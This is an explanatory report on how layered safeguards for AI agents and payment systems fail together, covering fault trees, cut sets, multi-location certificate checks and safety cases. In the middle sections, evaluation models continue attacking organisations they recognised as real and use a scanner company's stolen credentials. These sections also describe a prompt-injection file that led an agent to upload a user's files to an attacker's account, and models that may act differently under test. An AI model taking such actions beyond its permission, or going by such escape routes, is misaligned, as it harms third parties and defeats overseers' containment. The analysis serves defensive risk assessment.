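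When all the administrators work for the same company, the most direct safeguard is to require approval from someone outside it, because a manager who can threaten ten administrators can't dismiss an outside accountant. The outsider must know enough to judge the change and be independent of everyone who might profit from it. Outsiders can collude too, and in ACFE's cases, frauds that involved suppliers or customers had higher median losses than those among employees. The outsider should also log in through a separate identity provider.

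Delays can turn detection into prevention by giving people time to object, such as 24 hours before a policy change takes effect. A day's delay on deleting databases would have outlasted the hours in which the Akhter brothers acted. But a delay works only if someone reviews pending changes and has the power to stop them. The typical fraud in ACFE's data ran for a year before anyone found it, and a 24-hour delay would not have changed that. Urgent security repairs also need a faster route, which colluders will try to use.

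Public logs don't stop anything by themselves. The Ronin theft was immediately visible on a public blockchain, yet nobody at Ronin noticed for six days, until a user complained that a withdrawal had failed. A log can also mislead if one party controls what each reader sees. Tong and colleagues note that AID-Guard's store could present an older but consistent version of its records undetected. Independent witnesses who compare their copies would expose this, unless they colluded too. A company can keep its payments confidential by giving the witnesses only cryptographic hashes of the entries.

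Suppose the payments company keeps its two administrators, but holds every policy change for 24 hours and notifies an outside accountant, who can cancel the change without anyone else's approval. Suppose also that the probability that both administrators are corrupt is 0.0001, the probability that the accountant is corrupt is 0.01, and an honest accountant overlooks one bad change in ten. If these risks are independent, a corrupt change gets through with a probability of about 0.000011, roughly a ninth of what it was before. Most of the remaining risk comes from the accountant's inattention, which the company can measure by planting forbidden changes, as Raftari proposes for other reviewers.

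## Can authorisation catch an action based on wrong facts?

A company with honest administrators, sound hardware and a faultless gateway can still pay a thief. Authorisation determines who may do what, but the decision to allow an action also depends on facts, such as which bank account belongs to a supplier. The gateway usually takes those facts from records that other people keep.

### A payment that passes every check

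In the example of the €4,200 invoice, the gateway pays an impostor because the supplier record contains a false account number. It would do the same even if ten administrators had approved its policy and a chip had attested to its software.

Clark and Wilson's 1987 paper on commercial security explains why. Double-entry bookkeeping keeps a company's records consistent with each other, which a computer can check by itself. The false payment passes that test, because the money left the bank and the books show that it did. External consistency, meaning that the records match the world, is harder to check because a computer usually has no sensors to observe the world. Businesses check it indirectly through separation of duty, in which each person sees a different part of a transaction.

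That doesn't help here, because none of the people who ordered the paper, saw it arrive or received the invoice saw who owned the bank account.

Clark and Wilson also required a system to treat information from outside, such as anything a person types, as unverified until an approved procedure accepts or rejects it. In the payments company, the time for that check was when someone typed in the new account number, perhaps weeks before the agent read the invoice. By the time the gateway consulted the record, the number looked like any other.

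Recent designs for AI agents make a similar distinction. *Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening* (ElBendary, 2026) separates structural integrity from semantic safety. Simple programs with fixed behaviour check structure, such as whether a request has the right format and belongs to the right business process. Language models and classifiers assess meaning, including whether content is harmful or manipulative. ElBendary does not guarantee how well the semantic checks work, and argues that structural checks cannot make up for weak semantic ones.

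A false account number can get past both layers because its format is correct and nothing in it is harmful or manipulative. ElBendary requires that the system be able to compute each condition from what it observes, and it can't observe who owns an outside bank account. His worked example, an agent that screens job applicants, has the same gap. The checks ensure that the agent scores only permitted qualities such as skills and certifications, but an applicant who invents a certificate would satisfy them. ElBendary argues for the design but leaves testing it on a working system to future research.

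### Tests that were supposed to be offline

In 2026, several AI models attacked real organisations while doing what their testers had asked. The testers had permitted attacks on simulated targets and had told the models they had no internet access, which was false.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account. On 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests and began reviewing past runs. It examined 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet and found three incidents, which involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic began notifying the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.

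All three incidents involved test environments run by Irregular, a company that helps AI laboratories measure what their models can do in a cyberattack. In each test, Claude had to find hidden information on another machine in a fictional network. The machines had a live internet connection because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. In its instructions, Anthropic told Claude there was no connection and set no limits on where Claude could look.

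The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

| Model | What it reached | How it responded to the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A real company with the same name as the fictional target, including a database with several hundred rows of live data | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5, in one run | A public software registry, where its harmful package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems | Considered early on that the internet might be real, then decided it was simulated |
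| An internal research model, in one run | One company's application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Concluded late in the run that the target was real, and stopped |

In two of its four runs, Opus 4.7 reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 took the date on the systems, 2026, as a sign that somebody had staged the environment. When automated scanners began installing its package, it assumed they were part of the test. One scanner belonged to a security company, and Claude obtained that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems.

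Only the newest of the three models stopped. Anthropic considers this consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but cautions that these were isolated incidents in different tests, not a controlled comparison. Three models in three situations are weak evidence of a trend. Opus 4.7 noticed the false premise in every run and carried on, which shows that noticing isn't enough. An operator therefore needs a rule that tells an agent to stop and ask when the facts behind its permission turn out to be wrong.

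The false belief also weakened several seemingly separate protections at once, because they all depended on the same unchecked statement about a network connection. Anthropic ran the tests without the classifiers and monitoring that accompany its public models, a practice it considers safe only if the environment is properly contained. Nobody had verified every route to the internet beforehand or watched the logs as the tests ran. The models still had their safety training, but they had reason to think that nothing they attacked was real.

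The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time it published hadn't detected the activity either.

### One contractor, several laboratories

Irregular worked for competing laboratories, so the mistake affected more than one of them. On 29 July it told OpenAI about an incident involving OpenAI's models, and OpenAI made the incident public on 4 August. Those models, too, had been told they were offline and given a fictional target whose name matched a real domain. One model exploited a weakness in the real website, then found and used credentials for running the site. Meta separately disclosed that one of its models had breached a company during an Irregular test, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*.

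Separately trained models from different laboratories made much the same mistake. They had all received the same false information and met the same misleading name, which could explain the mistake without any similarity in how they were built. Using different models helps against errors in reasoning, but it does little when every model reasons from the same wrong premise.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, which Blaze Media's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) dates to 14 August, explains that Irregular normally checks whether a fictional company shares its name with a real one. In this case the real domain was obscure and the check missed it. The models' instructions included the simulated target's internal addresses, and in the great majority of runs the models stayed inside the simulation. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000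 of its advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run, which made them hard to spot in logs already full of hacking against simulated targets.

The account is less satisfactory on how much happened, because Irregular gives no total. It attributes the problem to a single evaluation scenario and says that the later disclosures aren't materially separate incidents. But Anthropic describes three incidents, each in a different fictional scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". He is right, and the distinction matters when estimating risk. Three laboratories' disclosures include at least five breaches, which would count as one event if grouped by cause. Some of the breaches may have hit the same organisation.

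Woodward also questioned the remedy. Irregular plans to recheck names continually, because someone can register a matching domain after a test has been designed. Rechecking would catch a domain registered later, but wouldn't by itself improve a check that missed an existing one.

By contrast, in a test at the UK's AI Security Institute, the facts were right but the permission was incomplete. The institute had enabled internet access so that agents could download tools. Its instructions listed the networks that the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that they weren't, but didn't explain how they were allowed to use the internet. According to OpenAI, the institute identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the scope of the test, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. The test began on 25 July, and monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. The institute contained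 the activity within about an hour.

Anthropic thinks its own incidents might not have happened if the instructions had clearly specified which systems were in scope. The institute's experience suggests such a list is worth having but may not be enough. Testing the network is a more direct way to correct a false belief about it. Before each run, the laboratory could use its own program to try to reach an outside address from inside the environment. This takes seconds, and the result doesn't depend on whether the laboratory and the contractor have understood each other.

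### The right destination and the wrong account

Sometimes a system could have checked the missing fact itself but had no rule requiring it to. Anthropic describes such a case in Claude Cowork. The agent could send data only to an approved list of internet domains, which had to include Anthropic's own service because Cowork can't work without it.

An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's workspace could lead Claude to upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on that service. The network filter allowed the upload because the service was on its list of permitted destinations. The files reached the attacker even though the isolation around the agent worked as designed.

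Anthropic had thought of the list as a set of places that Claude could safely contact. It now describes each entry as a grant of capability, covering everything that anyone can do through that domain. When Anthropic approved its own service, it had also approved uploads to any customer's account. Similarly, a rule that the payments agent may contact only the company's bank does not limit whose account receives the money.

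The filter that accepts only the session's own token closed this gap because it checks the account as well as the address. An attacker's key no longer works, even though the destination is still on the list.

This repair let the system check whose account it was against its own records, since Anthropic had issued the token. The payments company can't do the same for its suppliers, because it didn't open their bank accounts. Operators looking for gaps of this kind can therefore start by listing the facts that their own systems created and comparing every request with those, but they need another method for facts that originate elsewhere.

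### What the signers saw at Bybit

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. The money was in a wallet that required several people to approve each transfer, as in the threshold schemes companies use to divide authority among administrators.

The signers believed they were approving a routine transfer between two of Bybit's own wallets, because their screens showed one. But the transaction they signed gave the thieves control of the wallet. All the signers, including the chief executive, Ben Zhou, had used a web page provided by the wallet company Safe. Investigators traced the false display to Safe's systems, and Safe said attackers had compromised a developer's computer. Nobody stole the signers' keys, and no evidence suggests the signers colluded.

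The wallet's software then did its job. It checked that enough authorised people had signed this exact transaction, and they had.

Suppose the display is false once in 10,000 transactions, and that each signer independently notices a false display with probability d. With n signers, the chance that a false transaction goes through is

P = 1/10,000 × (1 − d)ⁿ.

If the false page looks exactly like a real one, d is zero and P stays at one in 10,000, whether there are three signers or thirty. If one signer instead reads the transaction on a separate device that the attacker hasn't compromised, and notices a mismatch nine times out of ten, P falls to one in 100,000.

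The signers' hardware devices could have served as an independent second display. But the devices showed the transaction in a technical form that people couldn't readily interpret, so everyone relied on the web page.

*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that addresses part of this problem by tying each approval to one exact payment. The system puts the payer, payee, account, amount and other details into a fixed format and computes a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any detail changes. Each approver authorises that digest. The component that sends the payment then recomputes the digest from the actual bank instruction and refuses to send it if the two digests differ.

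In one example, a finance director and a second approver authorise a $60,000 transfer to a long-standing supplier. If someone changes the supplier's account number after the first approval, the digest no longer matches and both people must approve again. This is useful because many frauds involve a late change of account, but it doesn't help if the account number was already false when the first person approved it.

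Requiring people to sign a digest of the exact transaction also wouldn't necessarily have saved Bybit, whose signers signed the exact transaction that went through. People can't read a digest, so they rely on software to show them the details. If that software is compromised, they will approve the digest of one payment while looking at the details of another. The approach therefore depends on what displays the details, which would ideally be a device that shares as little as possible with the system that prepared the payment.

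Blackburn and colleagues are executives of ChainIT, the company that sells the system, and they first released the paper as a company white paper, so its claims for the product deserve some caution. Its list of remaining risks is more persuasive, because it counts against the product. The system doesn't stop someone from deceiving an authorised person about an invoice or its beneficiary, or stop people who satisfy the approval rules from colluding. It also doesn't correct wrong data from an official source. An irreversible payment stays lost even if fraud produced the approval. The list also includes the compromise of ChainIT's own infrastructure, which would be a shared cause of failure for every customer relying on it.

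### Looking from several places

Certificate authorities have a similar problem and a remedy whose results have been measured. A browser relies on a certificate to confirm that it has reached the right website. Before issuing one, an authority checks that the applicant controls the domain. It typically gives the applicant a random value to publish there, then looks up the domain to see whether the value is there.

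An attacker who can divert internet traffic can defeat this check. The authority's request goes to the attacker's server, which returns the expected value, and the authority issues a genuine certificate to the wrong person. The authority has followed its procedure correctly but relied on a false observation. In 2018, Henry Birge-Lee and colleagues at Princeton University demonstrated such attacks against five large authorities, using domains they controlled. They also studied 1.8 million certificates and concluded that an attacker could have obtained a certificate in this way for the vast majority of the domains covered.

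The remedy is to perform the same check from several places on the internet. A diversion often affects only some networks, so an authority that checks from Ohio, Oregon and Frankfurt may reach the real server from at least one of them. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit authority that issues free certificates, adopted this method in February 2020 and used it to issue more than half a billion certificates in the first year. A study of that year found that the method added negligible delay and that about as many legitimate requests failed as with a single location.

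Grace Cimaszewski and colleagues, also at Princeton, measured the security benefit in 2023, using about a million certificates and simulated attacks from many different networks. The share of attacks that succeeded against the median domain fell from 24% with one location to 12% with Let's Encrypt's arrangement.

That is a clear improvement, but smaller than independence would predict. Let's Encrypt required its main location and at least two of three remote ones to agree. If each location had been fooled 24% of the time, independently of the others, an attack would have succeeded with probability

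0.24 × (3 × 0.24² × 0.76 + 0.24³) ≈ 0.035.

The measured figure was more than three times as high. The comparison is rough, because the percentages are medians across domains and the study also counted attacks on the system that looks up domain names. Still, one would expect some dependence, since the remote locations were all in one company's cloud and a large diversion can affect many networks at once. Cimaszewski and colleagues found that adding two locations in other companies' clouds, and requiring every location to agree, would raise the median to over 99%.

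The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on rules, has made such checks compulsory. Since 15 March 2025, authorities have had to check from at least two remote locations, and since 15 September 2025 they have had to refuse a certificate if too many locations disagree. The minimum number of remote locations has since risen to four and will become five on 15 December 2026. Locations must be at least 500 kilometres apart, and those that agree must span at least two of the regions used to allocate internet addresses.

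When an authority uses between two and five locations, the rules allow one to disagree. This prevents a local network fault from blocking legitimate applicants, but gives up some of the security that full agreement would provide. The payments company would face the same choice if it required three sources to confirm an account number.

Checking from extra locations doesn't help if the false information is at the domain itself. An attacker who has taken over the website's server, or the account that controls its domain name, will pass the check from every location, because the checks, though made from independent locations, all rely on the same domain.

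### When several sources are really one

Companies often collect signed evidence from one another so that they don't have to rely on a single account. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (Li and Xia, 2026) proposes a format for evidence about an agent's actions across organisations. One party signs a statement of the agent's authority, another records the policy decision, and a third records what happened. No party can overwrite another's statement, so disagreements remain visible.

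According to Li and Xia, a valid signature is evidence that a particular party issued a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the statement is true. A compromised system can sign false evidence in the correct format, which they call evidence laundering. Colluding parties can also produce false records that agree with each other. Comparing the records with an independent source may expose this, unless every source the reader accepts is part of the collusion.

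Li and Xia haven't built or tested their proposal. Its main practical value here is its account of independence. They argue that whether two sources are independent depends on who controls the party that signs, the information behind its statement, the original record, the policy for accepting evidence, and the service that reports whether a credential is still valid. The layout of the system isn't enough to establish independence. If two companies copy a fact from the same database, their two signatures are not independent evidence for it.

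In ElBendary's design for detecting collusion, an agent submits the plan it followed, and a checker compares the plan with the system's log. ElBendary argues that agents who coordinate outside the permitted channels will leave a mismatch. This holds if the plan mentions a step that the log lacks. But if the agents also leave the step out of the plan, the two records agree and both are incomplete. The comparison tests internal consistency, so it can't detect this failure of external consistency.

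The payments company can ask where each piece of evidence for the new account number came from and whether the impostor could have influenced it.

| Evidence for the new account number | Where it comes from | Independent of the impostor? |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice and the supplier record both show it | The impostor's message | No |
| Two AI agents and a manager find the invoice convincing | The same invoice | No |
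| Someone confirms it at the telephone number in the message | The impostor | No |
| Someone confirms it at a number from the original contract | The supplier, before the fraud began | Yes, unless the impostor also controls the supplier's telephone |
| The payee's bank confirms the name on the account | The bank's check when it opened the account | Mostly, though an impostor may have an account in a similar name |

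The first three rows could fill a file with apparent corroboration from five or six people and programs, all of it based on one message, while the fourth row is a single telephone call.

Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer the check in the last row, which compares the payee's name with the name on the account before a transfer. Businesses can opt out when they submit payments in batches. A company whose agent pays in batches might opt out for convenience and lose one of its few outside sources.

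Independent checks take time, so it matters when a company makes them. Suppose it changes 500 supplier account numbers a year and pays 20,000 invoices, and each call to a supplier takes 15 minutes. Calling about every change takes 125 hours a year, while calling about every invoice takes 5,000. It usually makes sense to check a fact when it enters the system, as Clark and Wilson's rule about outside information suggests. The gateway can then refuse to pay into any account whose number lacks confirmation from someone other than the person who entered it.

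Some facts change without anyone editing a record. An environment that was offline in March may have a connection in April, and a fictional company name may become a real one. Blackburn and colleagues give each piece of evidence a source, a retrieval time and an expiry date, and their system holds or rejects a payment when required evidence has expired. This catches outdated facts but not facts that were wrong from the start, so the company still has to choose its sources well.

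Sometimes no independent source exists. A new supplier may have no earlier contract, and every document about it may come from the supplier. If intruders control the real supplier's email and telephone, a call to the trusted number reaches them too. More approvals would add little in either case. The company can instead limit the loss from a wrong fact, for example by capping payments to any account at €2,000 in its first 60 days, or by paying only after the goods have arrived. The cap would hold back part of the €4,200 invoice and might annoy an honest supplier, but it would also give the real supplier time to complain that it hadn't been paid before the company sent the rest.

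## Can the chance of a joint failure be estimated in advance?

The payments company now has a long list of possible repairs. It could call suppliers about new account numbers, move the gateway to its own computer, add a second identity provider or give an outside accountant a veto. It probably can't afford all of them this year, so it would help to know how much each one lowers the chance of paying the wrong account.

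### From a fault tree to cut sets

Engineers approach such questions with fault trees, which H. A. Watson of Bell Laboratories devised in 1962 to study the launch controls of the US Minuteman missile. An analyst writes the unwanted outcome at the top and works backwards through its causes. An OR gate joins causes if any one of them is enough, and an AND gate joins them if all must occur. Each branch ends in a basic event, and the analyst assigns it a probability.

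One branch of the company's tree is a corrupt policy change, which needs approval from both administrators. Each approval could come from a corrupt administrator, or from an intruder who controls the identity provider and logs in under that administrator's name. If A and B stand for the corrupt administrators and I for the compromised identity provider, the branch is

(A or I) and (B or I).

Multiplying this out gives four combinations: A and B, A and I, I and B, and I and I, which is just I. Since I is enough alone, the two combinations that add an administrator to it are redundant. That leaves two minimal cut sets, {A, B} and {I}.

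An analyst who overlooked that both approvals depend on the same identity provider would treat them as independent. If each administrator has a 0.01 probability of being corrupt and the identity provider has a 0.001 probability of being compromised, each false approval has a probability of about 0.011, and multiplying the two gives 0.00012. The correct probability of both approvals being false is about 0.0011, roughly nine times as high. A fault tree can therefore account for a common cause only if the analyst has recognised it.

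### The payments agent with invented numbers

The yearly probabilities in this table are invented, and the calculation treats the basic events as independent. "Hostile" agents include those misled by malicious instructions.

| Minimal cut set | Invented yearly probability | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| False supplier record | 0.01 | 71% |
| Compromised host or hardware root | 0.002 | 14% |
| Hostile agent and flawed gateway | 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 | 7% |
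| Compromised identity provider | 0.001 | 7% |
| Two corrupt administrators | 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 | 1% |

The total is 0.0141, or about 1.4% a year. Adding the rows slightly overstates the risk because two of these events could happen in the same year, but the exact figure also rounds to 0.014.

The three single-event cut sets make up about 92% of the total. Halving the chance of a false supplier record lowers the total by 35%, while halving the chance of a hostile agent, perhaps by buying a better-trained model, lowers it by under 4%.

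These conclusions depend on the inputs, as the next table shows.

| Change to the inputs | Total | Largest contributor | Effect of halving the chance of a hostile agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.014 | False supplier record (71%) | 4% lower |
| Calls to suppliers cut false records to 0.0005 | 0.005 | Host or hardware root (43%) | 11% lower |
| One corrupt administrator in ten recruits the other | 0.015 | False supplier record (67%) | 3% lower |
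| A hostile agent gets past the gateway half the time | 0.038 | Hostile agent and flawed gateway (66%) | 33% lower |

The last row may be the most realistic for a capable agent. Using 0.02 treats a flaw in the gateway as bad luck, but a hostile agent would look for one. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which is voluntary US guidance, advises developers to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". The same tree can therefore give the company reason to fix its bookkeeping or to worry about its agent, depending on one number that nobody has measured.

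The ranking also leaves out the size of the loss. If a false record costs the company one €4,200 invoice and a compromised host costs it €500,000, the expected yearly losses are €42 and €1,000, so the host is the more urgent problem.

### Where nuclear engineers get their numbers

Few nuclear plants will ever have all their backup pumps fail together, so a plant's own records are nearly useless for estimating how often that happens. US analysts therefore pool records from many plants. Idaho National Laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* explains that they search three collections of failure reports for common-cause events and use the most recent 15 years of data, so the results reflect current performance. Ma and Kvarfordt (2022) published the resulting estimates for the regulator in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*.

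Their main measure is the alpha factor. For a group of m identical components, nₖ is the number of failure events in which exactly k of them failed, and

αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ).

For instance, out of 100 failure events in groups of three pumps, 95 might disable one pump, four might disable two and one might disable all three. Then α₃ is 0.01. If such a group has a failure event every two years on average, it loses all three pumps about once in 200 years. Unlike a single beta factor, the alpha factors distinguish losing two components from losing all of them.

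Pooling data on joint failures works only if everyone counts them in the same way. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System* is a guide to collecting, classifying and coding these events. Analysts assign each event to a cause group, such as design, environment or human action. Because joint failures are rare even in pooled data, analysts start with a probability distribution based on earlier experience and update it as new events come in.

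Several countries also exchange failure records. They found that complete common-cause failures, in which every redundant component failed, resulted mainly from human actions in design or operation rather than manufacturing defects. That finding may well apply to containment, even though the failure rates of pumps do not.

### What agent operators lack

Operators of AI agents have only begun to agree on what to count. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposed that AI providers define incidents in advance, drawing on aviation, the life sciences and nuclear power. The US agencies published their definitions in October 2026. They define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. A near miss is an event that fell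 short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

The definitions are a good start for studying how agents misbehave, but less suited to studying how boundaries fail. NIST, NSA and CISA treat an agent's actions as instructed if they result from a prompt injection. An agent that gets past three boundaries on its own initiative would therefore count as the cause of a control incident, but not if a malicious web page led it past them. A payment based on a false supplier record wouldn't count either. To estimate how much boundary failures depend on one another, the data should record each boundary, whether it held and what made it fail, regardless of who was to blame.

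ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a US government workshop in May wanted common reporting formats and consistent terms for classifying incidents. The workshop report also stressed detailed records of the outside services that AI systems depend on. Those records would be especially useful for estimating the chance of a joint failure, because they could show which suppliers many operators share. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes reporting and information sharing as planned work.

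Exposure counts are also scarce. Ten escapes in a year are alarming if operators ran 1,000 agents, but much less so if they ran a billion. Anthropic's figure of six runs out of 141,006 is one of the few published with a denominator, but it counts a ten-minute run the same as one lasting several days. Since Irregular's incidents usually occurred hundreds of steps into a run, steps or hours might be a better unit.

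The lack of near-miss reports especially distorts estimates of dependence. If a sandbox fails 100 times and a network filter behind it stops the agent in 90 of those cases, the filter's failure rate given a failed sandbox is 10%. But if companies report only the ten cases that caused harm, the filter failed in every published case, and a reader would conclude that it is worthless.

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes the kind of event that usually goes unreported. In September 2026, a model in training reached the internet through a misconfigured network service. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. A few hundred such reports, including those in which the monitoring also failed, would be enough to estimate how network and monitoring failures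 are related.

Companies have little reason to volunteer information about near misses. According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the US guidance asks companies to share near misses with the government voluntarily, after they have met their legal reporting duties. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wants developers to count an attempt as an incident even when a safeguard prevents it or the model gives up for strategic reasons. Counting these attempts would supply many of the missing cases.

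### How far testing can go

A company can also attack its own system many times and count the failures. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest value of p that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 clean trials, the company can claim a failure rate of at most about one in 1,000. To claim one in a million, the rate that three independent layers seemed to give, it would need about three million clean trials. With 20,000 agents working at once and one day per trial, that would take 150 days. But a one-day trial is short, since OpenAI's agents took 45 days to get from their first message to administrator access. The trials also aren't independent if the agents share a service.

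Ricky Butler and George Finelli examined this problem in 1993 for software whose failure could kill people. The target for such software may be one failure in a billion hours. By the rule above, showing this would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 34 years on 10,000 machines. Redundancy doesn't reduce the testing needed. A designer could measure the modest failure rates of several redundant components and multiply them, but only by assuming they fail independently. Measuring the dependence directly means observing joint failures, which are about as rare as the failures the designer couldn't observe.

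Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They asked how confident an observer should be after a long period without failures. If the observer starts out with no preference among possible failure rates, and the system then runs for time T without failing, the chance that it survives a further time s is

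T / (T + s).

After one year without a failure, the chance of a second is only one half on that evidence alone. It would take 999 years without a failure to be 99.9% confident of getting through the next one. An observer may have other grounds for confidence, such as a careful development process or a proof. But for extremely low failure rates, nearly all the confidence would have to come from those grounds, and testing couldn't confirm them.

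Modest claims are still possible. The payments company's total of 0.014 a year is roughly 1,600 times as high as one failure in a billion hours, and testers could learn a good deal from a few thousand trials of a gateway that fails once in 100 attempts. The arguments apply mainly to estimates like one in ten billion, reached by multiplying the failure probabilities of many layers.

Containment is also harder to test than the aircraft software that Butler and Finelli had in mind. The bound of 3/n holds only if future attempts resemble the trials, and an attacker can choose attempts that don't. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to track whether models do this.

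Operators also keep replacing the model they tested. After 30,000 trials without a failure, a company can claim a failure rate of at most one in 10,000 for the model it used. If it installs a more capable model the next month, the old trials still show that the boundaries held against a weaker model, but the company has to start counting trials again for the new one.

The count of tests without a failure also restarts after each repair. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes continuous tests in which teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* sorts these agents' findings into escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication across isolated tasks. Each discovery lets engineers fix a flaw, but it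 also means that the system they were testing had failed a test, and the repaired system has yet to build up a record.

### Sandbox scores and safety cases

Operators can already compare sandboxes with the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, the 0-to-4 scale that the head of Coder applied to OpenAI's environment. According to TechRadar, the taxonomy appeared in March 2026, covers seven layers and has scores for 26 products, though nearly all the scores come from documentation rather than hands-on testing.

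The taxonomy combines layers in one respect, counting data theft as addressed if the file, network and credential layers each score at least 2. This rule checks that no layer is weak but not whether the layers would fail together, so they could pass even if one program enforced all three and one administrator could switch them all off.

The taxonomy could also list the host, administrator account and update channel that each layer relies on, and flag any that layers share. It already comes with a program that checks a product's claims against an actual sandbox, and its maintainers could extend that program to test whether disabling one layer affects another.

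A broader approach is to write a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presented them as one way for AI developers to explain why their systems are safe enough.

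OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each level of AI capability brings new complexity.

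The proposal covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news article by 卜, describes the review in more detail. Once the safety case is complete, another team member looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent, to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. A new vulnerability that might invalidate the safety case should trigger a plan for pausing every affected run.

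The containment part comes closest to testing dependence. OpenAI recommends attacking every service that a model could touch during training, such as an internet cache. Testers who do this are looking for a single shared component that lets an agent out (a cut set with one member). The package repository would have been an obvious target.

But neither The Indian Express nor 卜 describes any requirement to test whether one layer's failure makes another's more likely. A team could show that its sandbox resists attack and that its monitor detects known misbehaviour without checking whether someone who took over the sandbox's host could also blind the monitor. OpenAI said in November that it evaluates whether its combined protections are sufficient at each stage. Any such judgement assumes something about how the layers' failures are related, even if nobody writes the assumption down.

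The dissent would be a natural place to list every component that two or more parts of the argument rely on. The leaders' vetoes are less independent than they look, because all the leaders work for the same company and read the same safety case. An omission in that document could mislead each of them.

The guidelines also cover only training, not deployment. A company that uses an agent to pay invoices would have to adapt the idea itself.

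### A number or a map

People who want a numerical estimate can point to aviation, where US regulators adopted probability criteria for aircraft systems in 1970. To produce an estimate, an analyst has to state assumptions that others can challenge. The estimate also settles practical questions, such as whether €20,000 is better spent on telephone calls or on a second server. A list of shared components can't do that. Everything in the building shares a power supply, yet nobody proposes to start there, so knowing that a component is shared isn't enough to set priorities.

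The opposing view is that invented inputs produce an invented answer that looks credible. If the probability of a false supplier record might be ten times higher or lower than 0.01, the company's total lies anywhere between 0.005 and 0.10, but managers may remember only the 0.014. On this view, the company should list what each boundary depends on, look for any dependency that appears more than once, and remove or strengthen it. OpenAI could do this after July without estimating any probabilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges.

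NASA's experience gives some support to both sides. Early in the Apollo programme, a calculation of the chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and returning them safely gave an unacceptably low figure. This discouraged NASA from making more such calculations, and it relied on qualitative methods until the Challenger accident in 1986. After the accident, it began using probabilities again. The episode shows how easily an organisation can abandon calculations when the result is unwelcome, but also that NASA came to regard qualitative methods as insufficient.

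A map and a fault tree are both limited to what somebody thought to include. thezvi raises a similar worry about OpenAI's proposal, which asks developers to enumerate the remaining risks. The problem is somewhat smaller for a map. For example, nobody at OpenAI needed to imagine a message board to notice that thousands of isolated containers could all reach one repository with an internet connection.

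The map should come first, because a fault tree built without it will multiply the probabilities of failures that aren't independent. Rough estimates can then help the company decide what to fix, provided it tests how much they can change before the decision changes. In the original table, the false supplier record stays at the top unless its probability is below 0.002. A company that changes 500 account numbers a year can probably judge from its own experience whether the probability is above or below that threshold. There is no comparable record for estimating the chance that a capable agent defeats the gateway, so a range is more honest than a single figure.

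### Breaking one shared part on purpose

A tester can estimate the chance of two boundaries failing together by disabling the first and testing the second, rather than waiting for a joint failure, which may take centuries. If 3,000 trials against a working sandbox produce no escapes, the sandbox's failure rate is at most about one in 1,000. If the network filter then holds in another 3,000 trials with the sandbox switched off, its failure rate without the sandbox is also at most about one in 1,000. Multiplying these limits gives a joint failure rate of at most about one in a million after 6,000 trials, instead of the three million needed when testing both boundaries together.

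That result is valid only if switching the sandbox off resembles the way it would really fail. If a flaw in the host would disable both boundaries, a tester who only turns off the sandbox will find the filter still working. The test has to reproduce the shared cause, in this case by giving the test team control of the host.

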